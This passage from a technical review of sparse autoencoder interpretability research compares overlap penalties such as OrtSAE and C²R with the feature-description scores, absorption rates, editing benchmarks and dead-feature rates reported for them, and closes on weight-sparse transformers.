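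Results for other concepts were mixed. When the researchers swapped animals, the new animal appeared in 93.4% of answers with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without it. For locations, the SAE with the strongest penalty did slightly worse, at 56.4% against 60.0% without it. Miller and colleagues point out that a correct solution often doesn't need to mention the place, so the location test measures editing poorly.

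The comparison also depends on the strength of the edit. At a strength of 10, the new animal appeared in 48.7% of answers with the strongest penalty and 65.3% without it. At 500, it appeared in 67.8% with the penalty and 54.4% without it. If the penalty changes how strongly features normally fire, an edit of the same strength is a larger change relative to normal in one SAE than in the other. Scaling each edit to the feature's usual strength would make the comparison fairer.

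A second experiment, on the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, supports the result for names. The new name appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the old name remained less often under the two strongest penalties. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of a single training run.

In both experiments, the researchers adjusted the language model to work with the SAE. The results therefore show that a model can be adapted so that edits work more reliably, but not that a dictionary with less overlap gives better control over an unmodified model.

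Miller and colleagues also prove that the average error after an edit has an upper limit that grows with the mean squared cosine between features. This limit gives little guidance for a dictionary of this size, where even the lowest possible mean squared cosine is close to that of random directions. The proof assumes that the model reads each feature by projecting onto its decoder direction, but an SAE has a separate encoder that can cancel some of the interference.

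In one example, an edit worked neatly, but its effect would have been hard to predict from the feature's description. A feature in the most heavily penalised SAE fires on text about aquariums and fish tanks, and the language model described it as "Aquarium capacity or fish population size". When the researchers replaced the feature for Mike with this one, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the right answer, 624 pages.

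### Penalising only the nearest neighbours

Other methods focus on pairs of similar features. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises high cosine similarity between features to reduce absorption and the merging of independent features. Jin and colleagues trained OrtSAEs as a comparison for their own method, C²R, so the results for both come from the same model and the same judge.

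C²R finds each feature's nearest neighbour by decoder cosine and adds this penalty to the training objective:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^2 \left(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\right)$$

Here $j(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of feature $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between them, or zero if the cosine is negative. The list $z_i$ contains the feature's strength on each input in a training batch, and $\lVert z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Training can reduce the penalty by moving two directions apart or by using one feature to represent a concept that two had shared.

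The absorption example shows why this counteracts the usual sparsity penalty. When the poodle feature absorbs the dog feature's content, the sum in brackets rises from 3.65 to 4.42 and the squared cosine rises from 0.64 to 0.90, so the penalty for the pair goes up by 70%, while an ordinary sparsity penalty goes down. But the C²R penalty is well above zero even before absorption, so it also pushes the poodle and dog features apart when both work correctly. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress legitimate features whose directions are moderately close.

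C²R also acts on close pairs far more often than the penalty on all pairs does. At every fifth training step, it searches for neighbours within random blocks of 8,192 features. Two features that are each other's nearest neighbour would share a block about 6,000 times during training, assuming the batch size of 2,048 is measured in tokens.

The main comparison used SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Two of them, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, have no explicit penalty on overlap. A Matryoshka SAE is a nested dictionary, in which smaller subsets of features must also reconstruct the activations on their own. GPT-5-mini judged the descriptions, and the figures are averages over five training runs:

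| SAE | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Automated score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.931 |

Random directions would have a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09, so OrtSAE and C²R removed nearly all the overlap beyond that level. The automated score stayed the same. Based on the reported confidence intervals, C²R and BatchTopK are unlikely to differ by more than about one percentage point. This null result is much more informative than the matching test's, because the measured overlap between close neighbours fell by 70% and the estimate is far more precise.

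The result applies only to what the score measures. The penalty separates each feature from its nearest neighbour, but the judge rarely has to tell those two apart in the test. The scores were also above 90% already, leaving little room for improvement.

Jin and colleagues came close to testing the penalty with people. Their three annotators described and scored 30 features, some from BatchTopK SAEs and some from C²R SAEs. The paper uses those scores only to check the judge and does not report them separately for the two kinds of SAE. Comparing them would have tested the penalty directly, though only roughly, because there were so few features.

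### When the score and the overlap rise together

Jin and colleagues also varied the strength of their penalty and removed parts of it. These results come from single training runs. The last column shows how well the reconstructed activations preserve the language model's predictions, with 1 for perfect preservation:

| Version of C²R | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Automated score | Predictions preserved |
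|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (BatchTopK) | 0.332 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
| Strength 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| Strength 0.5 | 0.214 | 0.950 | 0.964 |
| Strength 1 | 0.168 | 0.941 | 0.963 |
| Strength 5 | 0.099 | 0.924 | 0.963 |
| Strength 10 | 0.078 | 0.917 | 0.952 |
| Penalty on all pairs | 0.566 | 0.949 | 0.944 |
| Penalty that ignores the cosine | 0.433 | 0.987 | 0.844 |

As the strength rose, overlap fell at every step, but the score rose to a peak of 0.950 and then returned to about where it started. Scores for the same method varied by about one point between training runs, so the peak may be partly luck. Either way, descriptions did not steadily improve as overlap fell.

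The last two rows contradict the assumption more directly. Both altered penalties produced more overlap than no penalty, and both raised the score. The version that ignored the cosine scored highest but preserved the model's predictions much less well. It may have scored well because it left out content that is hard to describe. An SAE that does this can have very clear features and still be a poor account of the network, so comparisons of automated scores also need to check reconstruction.

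In some SAEs, the penalty did come with a better score:

| SAE | Cosine without C²R | Cosine with C²R | Score without C²R | Score with C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.331 | 0.100 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| AbsTopK | 0.236 | 0.081 | 0.676 | 0.758 |

These gains of five and eight points conflict with the flat result for BatchTopK. The gain for TopK may come partly from an unusually poor unpenalised run, because unpenalised TopK SAEs scored 0.92 and 0.93 in two other settings. AbsTopK differs because its features can have negative as well as positive strengths, so one feature can represent two opposite things. Before the penalty, it had less overlap than BatchTopK but scored about 24 points lower. How a feature uses its direction seems to matter more here than how much it overlaps with other features.

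Jin and colleagues repeated the main comparison in five other settings, including two larger language models, a later layer and different training text. OrtSAE cut overlap by about two thirds and C²R by about three quarters. On average, OrtSAE scored 0.4 points lower than BatchTopK, and C²R scored 1.2 points higher. These were single runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance. If C²R does help slightly, the cause is probably something other than reduced overlap, because OrtSAE removed almost as much without improving the score.

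### Edits to an unchanged model

OrtSAE and C²R don't change the language model, so they are a better test of whether a less overlapping dictionary makes editing easier. Jin and colleagues used three tests. RAVEL measures whether an edit can change one attribute of something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how well switching off features removes a misleading association, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures how precisely changes to selected features affect the intended concept.

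On RAVEL, C²R performed about as well as BatchTopK. On the other two tests it did better:

| SAE | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption rate | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.331 | 0.268 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.037 |

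Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests, although their overlap was nearly twice that of C²R. They also had the least absorption. Ranking the SAEs by absorption gives the same order as ranking them by TPP, and the same order as ranking them by SCR except for one swap. This is weak evidence from only five kinds of SAE, but a link is plausible because switching off a general feature has little effect on inputs where a more specific feature has absorbed its content. If absorption does matter in this way, lower overlap may help editing mainly when it comes with less absorption.

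RAVEL's result is harder to reconcile with the successful name swaps, since both tests replace one piece of information with another. Differences in method could explain this. Miller and colleagues adjusted the language model around each SAE, used features they had already identified as names, and compared SAEs at one chosen edit strength. They counted whether the new name appeared, while RAVEL's score gives equal weight to changing the target attribute and leaving others unchanged. The name experiment found only small, inconsistent changes in side effects.

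### Features that stop firing

Reducing overlap can also leave more features dead. In the later version of the name experiment, the SAE with the strongest penalty used about two thirds as many features as the one without a penalty. Jin and colleagues found dead-feature rates of 0.06% for BatchTopK, 0.9% for C²R and 4.6% for OrtSAE.

Miller and colleagues measured overlap only among features that fire, so the measured overlap falls if one of two similar features stops firing, even when the directions of the remaining features don't change. Losing near-duplicate features could also make the remaining descriptions more distinct. Readers might find that helpful, but they would lose information if the dead feature had represented a finer distinction, such as poodles among dogs. Researchers could separate the effect of losing features from changes in the surviving ones by comparing only the features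 that survive in both SAEs.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* reports the opposite effect: its penalty greatly reduced the number of dead features. The penalty applies only to the general features at the top of a hierarchy, and it encourages each feature's *encoder* direction to be perpendicular to the *decoder* directions of the others. The encoders in the earlier poodle and dog example met this condition exactly, even though their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.8. The hierarchical penalty can therefore succeed without reducing decoder overlap, so its side effects may differ from those of the other approach.

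### Removing connections instead of separating directions

Miller and colleagues mention weight-sparse models as another way to build networks that are interpretable from the start, citing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In that paper, Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron uses only a few connections (its support). They then removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed a simple task, and judged interpretability largely by how small the remaining circuit was. Sparse models needed much smaller circuits than ordinary ones. Circuit size reflects how long an explanation of the network is, so this result is closest to the whole-dictionary claim. A small circuit could still contain neurons that people find hard to name.

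The experiment varied how many connections neurons have, but did not separately vary how much those connections overlap. Two neurons can have small supports that overlap completely, for example if both read from the same four inputs, but such pairs would be rare if the connections were random. With 1,000 possible inputs and four connections each, two neurons would share no input about 98% of the time, and their input directions would then be exactly perpendicular. Sparse weights therefore tend to reduce support size, support overlap and directional overlap together. To find out which of these makes circuits smaller, researchers would have to keep the number of connections fixed and vary only how many the neurons share.
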